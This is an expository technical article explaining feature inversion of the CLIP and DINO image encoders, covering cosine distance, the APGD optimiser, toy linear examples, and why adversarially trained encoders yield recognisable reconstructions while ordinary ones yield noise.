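# Feature inversion as a test of what an image encoder treats as similar

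## Image encoders and the similarity they define

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Two pictures count as similar when their embeddings are close, and engineers rely on this rule to search for images, find copies of copyrighted pictures and rate image quality. Feature inversion tests what a given encoder treats as similar by taking the embedding of a reference image and searching for another image with the same embedding. If the search succeeds, a person can compare the two images to see what the encoder treats as the same.

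Subtracting two pictures pixel by pixel is a simpler way to compare them, but it is a poor measure of how similar they look. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring a picture changes its look a great deal but its pixel values only a little. Conversely, nobody will notice if a photograph of gravel shifts by one pixel, though most of its pixel values change. Zhang and colleagues found that the internal activations of networks trained for other purposes, such as naming objects, matched human judgements of similarity far better than the standard formulas did. Networks with random weights did much worse, so training matters as well as architecture.

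### CLIP and DINO

CLIP and DINO, two encoders from 2021, are now commonly used to measure the distance between images, but their measures of similarity come from different sources.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from 400 million pictures and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. They trained two networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder, with outputs of the same length, so that one can compare a picture's embedding directly with a caption's. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 picture–caption pairs. Write sᵢₖ for the similarity between picture i and caption k. The penalty for picture i is then

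−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ),

where τ is a scaling factor that the training also adjusts. The penalty is small when the picture's own caption scores well above the other 32,767. A matching term does the same for each caption against all the pictures.

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that CLIP's similarity between images comes from their captions. Training never compares two images directly. Two photographs of spaniels end up close together as a by-product of being pulled toward similar texts. CLIP therefore probably preserves what people tend to write about pictures better than it preserves other details, but this is a guess from the training objective, and an encoder may well learn more than its objective requires.

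In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained DINO without captions or category labels on the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection sorted by object category. The procedure creates different views of each photograph by taking two large crops, which typically cover more than half of the picture, and several small ones. It also jitters the colours, blurs, and solarises (inverts the bright tones). Two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher", process different views of the same photograph, and training adjusts the student until its output agrees with the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights.

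An encoder can trivially satisfy such an objective by giving the same output for every image, a failure known as collapse. Caron and colleagues prevent it with two corrections to the teacher's output, one that stops any single number from dominating and one that keeps the output from becoming uniform. A collapsed encoder would treat all images as identical, which is the limiting case of everything that follows. DINO avoided collapse, and *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) considers it a seminal work, with DINOv2 as its direct successor.

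The encoders come in several architectures. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, processes them together, and collects information from all of them in one extra element whose final value serves as the embedding. A convolutional network such as ConvNeXt passes small filters over the whole picture. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) ran feature inversion on a ConvNeXt version of CLIP from OpenCLIP, an open re-implementation, and on a vision-transformer version of DINO. Both encoders take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The CLIP encoder returns an embedding of 640 numbers, and the DINO encoder returns one of 768.

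### Distance, and pictures at distance zero

To compare two embeddings one usually takes the cosine of the angle between them. Write φ(x) for the embedding of picture x, and u(x) for the same list of numbers rescaled to length 1. The cosine similarity of two pictures is the inner product of their rescaled embeddings,

sim(x₁, x₂) = ⟨u(x₁), u(x₂)⟩.

It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Croce and colleagues turn it into a distance:

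d(x₁, x₂) = √(1 − sim(x₁, x₂)).

The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2·sim, so d is the straight-line distance divided by √2. A similarity of 0.99 gives d = 0.1.

Without the square root, the distance would violate the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour never be shorter than the direct route. For three embeddings in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, 1 − sim is 1 between the first and the last but 0.29 for each half-step, or 0.59 in total, so the detour would be shorter. With the square root, the half-steps are 0.54 each, or 1.08 in total, which is longer than the direct distance of 1. The square root preserves order, so it doesn't affect which of two pictures is nearer to a third.

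A distance in the strict mathematical sense, a metric, must meet one more condition: only identical things may lie at distance zero. Here d fails, and mathematicians call a distance that fails only in this respect a pseudometric. Two different pictures can have embeddings that point in exactly the same direction. (They may even differ in length, since the cosine takes no account of it; "the same embedding" will mean the same direction.)

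Such pairs must exist because there are more possible images than embeddings. With 256 levels for each colour value, there are 2 to the power 1,204,224 possible images of 224 by 224 pixels, while an embedding of 640 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, can take at most 2 to the power 20,480 values. On average, more than 2 to the power 1,183,000 images share each embedding. The same-embedding set of an embedding consists of all the images that the encoder maps to it, or so close to it that the difference doesn't matter.

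We can't tell from the counting which images are in the set. Almost all possible images are static, so the set around a photograph of a spaniel might contain only that photograph and a great deal of static. It might instead contain many recognisable spaniels, or a spaniel and a teapot. These are very different results for a distance meant to stand in for human judgement of similarity.

### Invariance and sensitivity

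An encoder is invariant to a change in an image if the change moves the embedding little or not at all, and sensitive to it if the embedding moves far. Both terms describe how a particular encoder responds to a particular change, so one encoder may be invariant to a mirror flip and sensitive to a change of colour. Which property is useful depends on the task. Invariance to slight blur helps a search engine find a photograph after someone has recompressed it, but is a drawback in a program that chooses the sharpest of ten exposures.

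Some of an encoder's invariance is deliberately trained. DINO is trained to give the same output for different crops of a photograph and for versions with altered colours, which pushes it towards invariance to those changes, though never perfectly. CLIP's training alters images only by taking a random square crop, so any further invariance must come from its captions and architecture, and is harder to predict.

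The usual way to find out which changes an encoder ignores is to apply a chosen change to an image and measure the effect. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) tested their own similarity measure this way. It concatenates the embeddings of DINO and two CLIP models, and they had tuned it on human judgements. They flipped the reference image, or removed the colour, shading, structure, foreground or background from the images, and recorded how far the measure's agreement with people dropped. Flipping reduced agreement only a little. Removing colour, shading or structure reduced it more, and removing the foreground reduced it more than removing the background. This is indirect evidence about invariance, because a flip could move the reference's embedding without changing which of two candidate images is nearer to it. The results also apply to the tuned combination rather than to plain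 CLIP or DINO.

In *DiffSim*, Song, Liu and Shou (2024) make a common complaint about the plain encoders, that CLIP and DINO compress a picture into 768 numbers and so keep its category at the expense of its finer appearance. They are arguing for a rival measure, and a small number of outputs does not by itself determine which details those outputs carry.

All such tests cover only the changes that somebody thought to try, so a list of flips, crops and colour shifts, however long, will not reveal an invariance that nobody suspected.

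### Asking people

The standard test of whether a computed distance agrees with human perception is the two-alternative forced choice, or 2AFC. Participants see a reference picture and two others, and choose which of the two is more like the reference. The picture with the smaller distance d from the reference counts as the encoder's choice, and the encoder's score is the share of cases in which this matches the human choice. Guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues collected such judgements for the BAPPS dataset, using small image patches that they had blurred, shifted or otherwise distorted. For the NIGHTS dataset, Fu and colleagues used an image generator to produce each triplet of whole pictures from a single prompt, with differences in things like pose, layout or the number of objects. They began with 100,000 triplets, collected judgements over ten rounds, and dropped every triplet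 on which participants disagreed. About 20,000 remained, with an average of seven unanimous votes each.

That filtering helps because people hold several senses of similarity at once and can choose which to apply. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a red circle, which could be judged more like a red square or more like a blue circle. They add that human similarity judgments may not obey the rules of a distance. Keeping only unanimous cases makes the test cleaner but leaves out the pictures on which people disagree. A 2AFC test also checks only the order of distances, so an encoder can rank every pair correctly and still place an absurd image, absent from the test, at distance zero from the reference.

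### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, too small for people to notice, computed to move a network's output as far as possible. Croce and colleagues allow each colour value to shift by at most 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, and use an optimisation procedure to search for the most damaging combination of shifts within that limit. When they perturbed the reference pictures of the 2AFC test in this way, ordinary CLIP encoders gave almost no correct answers. Random noise of the same strength would do much less damage, because the damage depends on how the shifts combine. These encoders are therefore extremely sensitive to certain changes that people cannot see. An encoder with this fault can also have the opposite one, an unwanted invariance, where the embedding stays the same despite a difference that people can see.

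Adversarial training is the main defence. It puts the attack inside the training: for each picture, first find the perturbation that does the most harm to the network as it stands, then adjust the weights to reduce the harm, and repeat. Croce and colleagues start from finished encoders and continue the training on ImageNet with one of two existing methods. FARE penalises the quantity

max ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖² over all perturbations δ within the limit,

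where φ_orig is the encoder before this extra training and φ the one under adjustment. The new encoder thus has to give, for every slightly perturbed picture, about the embedding that the old one gave for the untouched picture. The other method, TeCoA, uses the ImageNet labels. It searches for perturbations that draw a picture's embedding away from the name of its correct category and trains the encoder to resist them. Since it needs a text encoder to embed the names, it works for CLIP and not for DINO, whereas FARE works for both. An encoder that has gone through such training is a robust encoder, and one trained in the ordinary way is a clean encoder. Neither FARE nor TeCoA makes any use of human similarity judgements, so if a robust encoder turns out to agree better with people, nobody trained it to.

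### Letting an optimiser choose the pictures

The search for an adversarial perturbation has a feature that can be put to another use: the experimenter need not guess in advance which change will matter, because the optimiser finds it. Feature inversion applies the same idea to pictures that an encoder cannot tell apart. Croce and colleagues state the task as finding an image x̂ that makes

cos(φ(x̂), φ(x))

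as large as possible, where x is the reference image. The reference itself would be a perfect answer, but the optimiser has no access to it. It has the 640 or 768 numbers of the embedding and a noisy grey image to begin from, which it alters step by step so as to raise the similarity.

An image that reaches a similarity close to 1 belongs to the same-embedding set of the reference, whatever it looks like. It may show the same spaniel facing the other way, or it may be static. In either case, the encoder has placed it where it placed the original, and a high score on a two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) test doesn't change that. However, each run finds only one member of a vast set, and which one it finds depends on the starting image and the optimiser's path as well as the encoder.

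## How an image is recovered from an embedding

To recover an image, an experimenter needs the reference image's embedding and the encoder, including its weights, because the search depends on how the encoder's output responds to a small change in each pixel. Mahendran and Vedaldi first applied this kind of search to modern deep networks in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2015). Croce and colleagues use a plain version of the search. Some of its settings leave traces in the recovered images that a viewer could mistake for properties of the encoder.

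### The objective and the starting image

The starting image z is flat grey with faint noise on top. On a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), every colour value begins at 0.5, and the program adds a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, which is at most eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The random seed fixes these amounts. The optimiser then looks for the change δ that minimises

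‖u(z + δ) − u(x)‖²,

where x is the reference image and u, as before, is the embedding rescaled to length 1. Two limits apply. All values of z + δ must stay between 0 and 1, and the length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, must not exceed 100.

Minimising the squared distance between two unit-length embeddings is the same as maximising their cosine similarity, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos. A cosine similarity of 0.99 therefore gives a loss of 0.02.

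At each step the optimiser needs the gradient, a list of 150,528 numbers that gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. A forward pass through the network computes the embedding, and a backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss through the layers to the pixels. Training a network uses the same computation, but training changes the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Writing x̂ for the current image, the gradient is

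−(2 / ‖φ(x̂)‖) · Jᵀ( u(x) − cos · u(x̂) ).

The term in brackets is the part of the target direction that is missing from the current embedding. The Jacobian, J, has 640 rows and 150,528 columns, and each row shows how one number in the embedding responds to each colour value in the image. Every gradient is therefore a weighted sum of these rows, and the optimiser can only change the image along such sums.

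### The optimiser

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the optimiser, Auto-PGD (APGD), to find adversarial perturbations. Inversion has the same form as an attack and differs mainly in the size of the perturbation it allows. In one of their attacks on the 2AFC test, Croce and colleagues limited the length of the perturbation to 3, or a root-mean-square change of about two steps out of 255 per colour value. With a limit of 100, the same program can change the pixels enough to produce a whole picture.

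APGD improves on projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a step against the gradient and, if the result lies outside the allowed region, moves it back in. This last move is the projection. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall after a few iterations, and that its success depends heavily on the size chosen. Write vₖ for the image after k iterations, g for the gradient at vₖ rescaled to length 1, η for the step size and P for the projection. One iteration of APGD computes a tentative image

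y = P(vₖ − ηg)

and then moves to

vₖ₊₁ = P( vₖ + 0.75(y − vₖ) + 0.25(vₖ − vₖ₋₁) ).

The last term, momentum, adds a quarter of the previous step to the next one, so a single gradient cannot completely reverse the search's direction.

Torchattacks, a third-party library of attacks, implements the projection for this kind of limit in two steps. It shrinks δ to the permitted length if the image is too far from the starting image, then sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This clipping can't move the image beyond the permitted distance, because the starting image's values are already between 0 and 1.

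The step size starts at twice the radius, which explains the initial value of 200 in the inversion recipe. It can shrink only at fixed checkpoints. For a budget of 500 iterations, Croce and Hein's formula places these at iterations 110, 205, 285, 350, 400, 435, 465 and 495. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After halving, the search resumes from the best image so far. Halving at all eight checkpoints would reduce the step size from 200 to about 0.8.

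A step of 200 equals the diameter of the allowed ball, so from any point in the ball it lands on or beyond the surface, and the projection brings any point outside back into the ball. For at least the first 110 iterations, the search therefore makes large jumps near the boundary of the allowed region, and it refines what it has found only later. Croce and Hein intended this division into exploration and refinement. They also found that with a larger iteration budget the loss improves more slowly at first but ends up better, so a run of 500 iterations differs from the first half of a run of 1,000.

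With the usual classification loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step variants on 32 of 43 defended classifiers. Those tests concerned small perturbations. More direct evidence for inversion comes from Croce and colleagues, who inverted the embeddings of 100 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Each run takes about 500 forward and 500 backward passes. The average cosine similarity between the recovered and reference images was 0.99 for the clean CLIP encoder and 1.00, to two decimals, for clean DINO and for the robust versions of both. Clean encoders return noise despite these high similarities, so a weak optimiser cannot be the reason.

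### What the radius allows

Croce and colleagues say only that the radius of 100 acts as a regulariser, a restriction that keeps the optimiser away from extreme solutions. How tight it is takes some arithmetic, on the assumption that colour values run from 0 to 1, as the starting grey of 0.5 implies. The images farthest from flat grey have every value at 0 or 1. Each of their 150,528 values is off by 0.5, so they lie 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194 away. A radius of 100 reaches a little over half that distance. It caps the root-mean-square deviation from grey at 100/√150,528 ≈ 0.26. (Strictly, the ball is centred on the noisy starting image, but the noise has a length of only about 7 and hardly changes these figures.)

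Many ordinary photographs lie outside the limit. A picture that uses all brightness levels equally has a root-mean-square deviation of 0.29 from mid-grey and lies 112 away. Any picture in which more than about 27 per cent of the values are fully black or white also lies outside, which excludes most product photographs on a white background. Even a low-contrast picture can lie outside, because the limit is measured from mid-grey and not from the picture's own average. An evenly dark picture with every value at 0.2, for example, lies 116 away.

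For such a reference, the optimiser cannot return the original, but it may be able to return a paler version. For example, if a reference is 150 away from grey, blending it with grey until two thirds of its contrast remains brings it exactly to the limit. The paler version will have the same embedding only if the encoder is sufficiently invariant to contrast. The near-perfect matches on COCO suggest that the radius seldom prevents a match, though it does restrict which matching images the optimiser can find. A recovered picture may look washed out because of the radius, so its paleness alone does not show that the encoder ignores contrast.

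### How many directions stay free

A match fixes very little of an image, at least by a count of dimensions. The CLIP embedding has 640 numbers, but the loss ignores its length, so a match imposes only 639 conditions on the image's 150,528 dimensions. That leaves 150,528 − 639 = 149,889 dimensions along which the image can change slightly without changing the embedding's direction, to a first approximation. For DINO, whose embedding has 768 numbers, it leaves 149,761. These figures assume that the conditions are independent at the image in question. If some are redundant, more dimensions are free.

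Like the earlier count of images, this count doesn't show what the matching images look like. Suppose an encoder divides the picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and returns the average red, green and blue of each. Its embedding has 588 numbers, fewer than CLIP's, so an image can change in 149,940 independent directions without changing its embedding. Yet all the images that share an embedding also share a thumbnail, and they would look much alike from across a room. Now suppose a second encoder returns 640 colour values from scattered places in the picture and ignores the rest. The sets of images that share an embedding have about the same dimension as CLIP's, but each set includes images as different as spaniels, teapots and static.

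### An encoder with two pixels

Because so many images match the reference embedding, the result of a run depends on where the search begins. For example, suppose an encoder returns the sum of an image's two pixel values, and the reference image is (0.8, 0.2). Its embedding is 1, so every image whose values add up to 1 is a match, including the mirror image (0.2, 0.8) and plain grey (0.5, 0.5). Comparing directions is not useful when the embedding is a single number, so the loss here is the squared difference between the sums.

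The search starts at (0.1, 0.5), where the sum is 0.6 and has to rise by 0.4. Both pixels contribute equally to the sum, so they have the same gradient and descent raises them by equal amounts. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining gap. The first step leads to (0.18, 0.58) and the second to about (0.23, 0.63). The search ends at (0.3, 0.7), which is 0.14 from the mirror image and 0.71 from the reference.

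Starting from (0.5, 0.1) with the same encoder and target, inversion recovers (0.7, 0.3), which is close to the reference. Both results have the same embedding because the encoder outputs only the sum of the pixels. The difference between the pixels, −0.4 in the first run and +0.4 in the second, stays the same from the starting image to the recovered one. Someone who saw only the second run might wrongly conclude that the encoder records which side is brighter.

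If the two pixels start equal, they always end equal. The same would happen to a full-sized picture if an encoder were exactly invariant to mirror flips. The gradient at an image that is its own mirror image, such as flat grey, would also be symmetrical, so no number of steps could produce a spaniel facing left or right. Real encoders are not exactly invariant, but this is one reason to add noise to the grey, since the noise makes the starting image asymmetrical.

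### The linear case

The two-pixel result holds for every linear encoder, that is, one of the form φ(x) = Ax with a fixed table of numbers A. Any image splits into two parts. One is a combination of the rows of A, and it alone determines the embedding. The other is at right angles to every row, and A turns it into zero. Each gradient is a combination of the rows, so descent changes only the part that the encoder sees. The recovered image therefore consists of

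the seen part of the reference + the unseen part of the starting image.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) present this result in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* for training models, where the unknowns are weights. The mathematics is the same when the unknowns are colour values. They add that descent ends at the match nearest to the starting point. Any other match differs from this one in the unseen part, at right angles to the path of descent, so by Pythagoras it is farther from the starting point.

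With the encoder that averages the pixels in each square, gradient descent shifts all the pixels in a square by the same amount until their mean matches the reference. If it started from noisy grey, the result would be a mosaic of the reference with the starting noise still visible. A photograph of a teapot would keep its fine detail but take on the coarse colours of the reference spaniel.

*Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) shows that the unseen part stays unchanged under a broad range of losses, because by the chain rule the gradient is always a combination of the rows. This includes the recipe's cosine loss, which compares only the directions of the embeddings. Because that loss leaves the length of the embedding open, the end point need not be the nearest match. APGD's momentum and its shrinking of δ also leave the unseen part unchanged, because both only add and rescale earlier moves.

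Clipping pixel values at 1 changes the difference between the pixels. Suppose a search with the two-pixel encoder starts at (0.2, 0.8) and has to reach a sum of 1.6. Equal increases would lead to (0.5, 1.1), but the second pixel stops at 1, so the first has to increase further. The search ends at (0.6, 1), and the difference has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.4.

Limiting the number of steps also increases the influence of the starting image. *Compressive sensing with un-trained neural networks* (2020) gives a formula for linear problems in which each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a given direction by 1 − ησ², where η is the step size and σ is the strength of the response in that direction. Suppose an encoder responds with strength 10 to one change in the image and with strength 1 to another. At a step size of 0.01, the first error vanishes in one step, while the second shrinks by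 1 per cent per step and takes about 230 steps to fall by 90 per cent. The search therefore first corrects errors to which the encoder is highly sensitive, and features it responds to only weakly may still depend heavily on the starting image when the search stops.

The embedding contains no information about the unseen part of the reference, so a better optimiser could not recover it. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) treats the general problem of reconstructing an object from too few measurements. There, too, the measurements determine one component, and only an assumption about what kind of object it is can narrow down the rest. The inversion recipe assumes almost nothing about images beyond the range of brightness and the radius.

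### Why a deep network follows it only loosely

In a deep network, the Jacobian changes with the image. A change that has no effect on the embedding when the image is flat grey may have a large effect once the outline of a dog has appeared, and the 640 patterns of sensitivity are different at every step. Over 500 steps, the search can therefore alter parts of the image that no gradient at the starting image would have changed.

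Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that a result similar to the linear one holds if, within a region around the start, the model's weakest response stays above some value α, its strongest stays below some value β, and the Jacobian changes little. Descent with small enough steps then finds a match and travels at most 4β/α times the distance to the nearest one. Nothing guarantees that a CLIP encoder meets these conditions. Even if it did, if its strongest response were a thousand times its weakest, the bound would allow a path 4,000 times the distance to the nearest match. APGD also begins with steps of length 200, far from the small steps near the start that the result assumes.

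Changing the random seed gives a rough check on how far the linear picture fails. Two noisy grey starts lie about 10 apart, or 6.5 steps out of 255 per colour value. If the encoder were linear and the search matched the embedding itself, the seen parts of the two results would be identical and the unseen parts would differ by at most 10, so the recovered images would look the same except for their grain. But Croce and colleagues found that changing the seed for a robust CLIP encoder sometimes flipped the picture from left to right. A photograph usually differs from its mirror image by far more than 10, so the flip was not simply carried over from the starting noise. Small differences between the starts probably changed the direction of the large early steps, and later steps built on the result.

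Mahendran and Vedaldi proposed running the search from several random starts to sample the images that a network treats as equivalent. With this recipe, every start is nearly the same grey, so the sample is narrow and may miss matches that are hard to reach from grey. The advantage of a grey start over a photograph is that it contains no dog, lettering or colour. If any of these appears in the recovered image, it must have come through the embedding or from what the encoder learned in training.

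## Why ordinary encoders return noise and robust ones return pictures

The inversion objective measures only how closely an image's embedding matches that of the reference image. An ordinary encoder responds so strongly to certain faint patterns that the optimiser can match the embedding using only these patterns, and the result looks like noise. Adversarial training weakens this response, so the optimiser has to make visible changes. It is less clear why those changes look so much like the reference.

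### Inversion as a targeted attack

An attacker who wants an encoder to treat a photograph of a teapot as a spaniel can minimise the same loss as feature inversion. The attack starts from the teapot instead of noisy grey, and it keeps the change too small to see, whereas inversion allows a change of up to 100. This is a targeted attack because it moves the embedding to a chosen place, not just away from where it was. Croce and colleagues note the analogy and conclude that an encoder without robustness will not give meaningful pictures unless the experimenter adds an image prior, an assumption about what natural images look like.

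The larger limit doesn't help by itself, because using more of it doesn't in itself lower the loss. An attacker who shifts every colour value by the full 4 steps out of 255 produces a perturbation of length 6.1, and inversion permits a change about 16 times as long.

Small changes to a picture can have large effects because it has so many pixels. Suppose one number in the embedding is a weighted sum of the picture's 150,528 colour values, and each weight is either w or −w, where w is small. If every colour value shifts by an amount of size ε with the same sign as its weight, the number changes by 150,528 times wε. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of their effects cancel, and the change is typically around √150,528 ≈ 388 times wε. The coordinated pattern therefore has about 388 times the effect of random noise of the same strength, though a person may see only faint grain in either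 case.

### A third number for the toy encoder

The encoder with two pixels can show what such a pattern does to inversion. Add a third number x₃, the strength of a faint fine pattern that covers the picture, and let the encoder return

x₁ + x₂ + 100·x₃.

The reference still has pixel values of 0.8 and 0.2, and the search starts from 0.1 and 0.5. Neither image contains the pattern. The output has to rise by 0.4, from 0.6 to 1. Since the gradient is proportional to (1, 1, 100), descent that raises each pixel by t also raises the pattern by 100t. The output then rises by t + t + (100 × 100t) = 10,002t, so t has to be about 0.00004. The search ends at (0.10004, 0.50004, 0.004).

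The embedding now matches the reference, but the pixels have hardly changed. Without the pattern, the same search raised each pixel by 0.2. The optimiser worked well, because it found the match nearest to the start, which is only 0.004 away. The nearest match without any pattern is 0.28 away.

Now suppose training reduces the factor from 100 to a smaller value c. Each pixel then rises by 0.4/(2 + c²), and the pattern rises by c times that amount.

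| Factor c | Change in each pixel | Change in the pattern | Share of the gap that the pixels close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00004 | 0.004 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.039 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.020 | 99.5% |

As the factor falls from 100 to 10, the pattern in the recovered image gets stronger, because the optimiser needs more of it to produce the same effect. In this example, a little robustness makes the noise worse. The pixels produce most of the effect only once the encoder responds to them about as strongly as to the pattern.

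Noisy images remain in the same-embedding set when the factor shrinks. If c is zero, adding the pattern at any strength leaves the embedding unchanged, so images full of it still match the reference. The search doesn't return them because the starting image has almost none of the pattern and the gradient no longer contains it. Adversarial training also doesn't change the number of values in the embedding, so the earlier count of 149,889 free dimensions applies equally to the robust CLIP encoder. A legible result shows where a search from grey leads, but most images in the set may still look like static.

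The toy example is misleading in one respect, because its recovered image looks like the starting image, whereas the clean encoders that Croce and colleagues inverted returned conspicuous noise. The optimiser's step length probably explains the difference. APGD's large early steps add a lot of fine pattern to the grey image, even where a trace would be enough.

### Inverting ordinary and robust classifiers

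An earlier experiment used much shorter steps and often started from photographs. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The networks were trained to classify either ImageNet or Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. Engstrom and colleagues used the activations just before the final classification step as the embedding and measured plain distance instead of the cosine.

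In the adversarial training, a seven-step attack changed each photograph by a vector of length up to 3 before the network learned from it. This training lowered accuracy on untouched photographs but raised it on attacked ones. On Restricted ImageNet, the ordinary network classified 98.0 per cent of untouched photographs correctly, and the robust network 92.4 per cent. Under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy was 4.7 per cent and the robust network's was 81.9 per cent. On the full ImageNet, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 0.1 per cent under attack, and the robust network's from 57.9 to 35.2 per cent.

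Engstrom and colleagues took two photographs and changed the first until its embedding nearly matched that of the second. With the ordinary network, the altered photograph tended to look almost the same as before, so it had nearly the same embedding as the second photograph but different content, as the toy encoder would suggest. With the robust network, the altered photograph came to resemble the second, whichever photograph they started from.

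They also started from random noise. Inverting the robust network again gave recognisable versions of the reference, while inverting the ordinary network gave nothing meaningful. Each run took 10,000 steps of length 1, with a limit of 1,000 on the total change. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels are never more than 388 apart, so this limit has no effect at that size. The difference between the networks therefore doesn't depend on a tight limit like the one in Croce and colleagues' recipe.

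In another test, Engstrom and colleagues varied the limit on how far the search could move from the starting photograph, and plotted how close it came to the target embedding. The search came close within a short distance for the ordinary network, but for the robust network it stayed well away from the target until the limit was far above 3, the largest perturbation used in training. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a robust network may give two images similar embeddings only if the images are similar in meaning, which goes beyond stability to small changes around each photograph.

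The curve alone shows only that a match requires a large change to the pixels, and heavy static is also a large change. The evidence for similarity in meaning comes from the recovered pictures, in which the change does look like the target. Some of the target's features appeared even when the limit was too tight for a good match.

To test a robust network trained on nine groups of animals, Engstrom and colleagues inverted references from ImageNet categories outside the training set, and also structured random patterns. The recovered images consistently resembled these references too, so the robust embedding records features that the nine-way classification doesn't need. If it recorded only the features needed for classification, the network might return a typical dog for every dog and something dog-like for everything else. The researchers judged the resemblance by eye, mostly on randomly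 chosen photographs, and collected no ratings from other people.

Finally, they inverted weighted averages of the embeddings of two photographs. With the robust network, this gave plausible intermediate pictures. With the ordinary network, the results looked much like the image the search had started from, a double exposure of the two photographs.

### Making CLIP and DINO robust

Engstrom and colleagues trained their robust networks as classifiers for over a hundred passes through the data. The robust CLIP and DINO encoders come from a much shorter procedure that starts from an already trained encoder.

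TeCoA, the older of the two methods, computes the cosine similarity fₖ(x) between the picture's embedding and CLIP's embedding of the phrase "A photo of" followed by the name of category k. For a picture x of category y, it penalises

max −log( exp f_y(x + δ) / Σₖ exp fₖ(x + δ) ) over all perturbations δ within the limit.

The penalty is small when even the worst perturbation leaves the picture closer to its own category's phrase than to the others. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways training on this penalty can distort an encoder. The penalty involves only the names of ImageNet's categories, so the similarity between pictures and other texts may drift. And because the cosine ignores the length of an embedding, training can change the lengths arbitrarily, which harms programs that use the raw embeddings.

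Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE to avoid both problems. Its loss covers the unperturbed picture as well as perturbed versions, so the new encoder also has to stay close to the old one on ordinary photographs. They prove that this preserves CLIP's link to text. For example, if an embedding moves by 5 per cent of its original length, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 0.1.

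In a comparison on a small CLIP encoder with perturbations of one step out of 255, TeCoA raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.2 to 70.3 per cent but lowered average accuracy on other image collections from 64.1 to 53.1 per cent. FARE left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1 per cent and lowered the average on the other collections only to 60.5 per cent.

Schlarmann and colleagues' main training procedure computes each attack with ten steps of projected gradient descent. It needs only two passes through ImageNet, which they estimate takes about 0.2 per cent of the computation used for CLIP's original training. Croce and colleagues adopted this scheme, limiting attacks to a change of at most 4 in each colour value on a scale of 0 to 255. The training makes encoders only partly robust. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained the small CLIP encoder with FARE at this limit, its ImageNet accuracy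 under attacks of the same size rose from 0 to 14.8 per cent, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 62.2 to 51.1 per cent.

The toy encoder shows which responses FARE tends to remove. Let the original encoder return x₁ + x₂ + 100·x₃ and the new one x₁ + x₂ + c·x₃, with c between 0 and 100, and let an attacker shift each of the three numbers by up to ε = 4/255, or about 0.016. The largest difference that the attacker can produce between the old output for a picture and the new output for its perturbed version is

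(100 − c)·|x₃| + (2 + c)·ε.

Lowering c increases the first term and decreases the second. The total falls whenever the pattern in the picture is fainter than the one an attacker can add (|x₃| < ε). For a picture with a pattern strength of 0.001, lowering c from 100 to 0 cuts the difference from 1.6 to 0.13. The values of the visible pixels are usually much larger than ε, so lowering the response to them would increase the total.

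When Croce and colleagues inverted CLIP and DINO encoders, the clean versions returned noise and the robust versions returned recognisable pictures. They tested a convolutional CLIP encoder fine-tuned with FARE or TeCoA, and a DINO vision transformer fine-tuned with FARE, so the contrast does not depend on one architecture or one fine-tuning method. It does not require captions or category labels either, since neither DINO's original training nor FARE uses them. The contrast also appeared when they replaced the reference embedding with CLIP's embedding of a phrase.

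Text encoders show a weaker form of the same effect. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's text encoders with a version of the FARE loss in which the attacker changes one character, then tried to recover 100 captions from their embeddings. For one CLIP model, the share of original words recovered rose from 34 to 46 per cent, though the words were mostly in the wrong order. Some of this gain may come from an easier search, because the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the recovered and original captions also rose, from 0.89 to 0.95. For images, the search already reached 0.99 with the clean CLIP encoder.

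### What the clean embedding still contains

FARE gives one reason to doubt that clean encoders return noise because their embeddings contain too little information about the picture. It trains the robust encoder to reproduce the clean encoder's embeddings of photographs. To the extent that this succeeds, the two encoders' embeddings of a spaniel hold much the same information, yet the search produces a spaniel only with the robust encoder.

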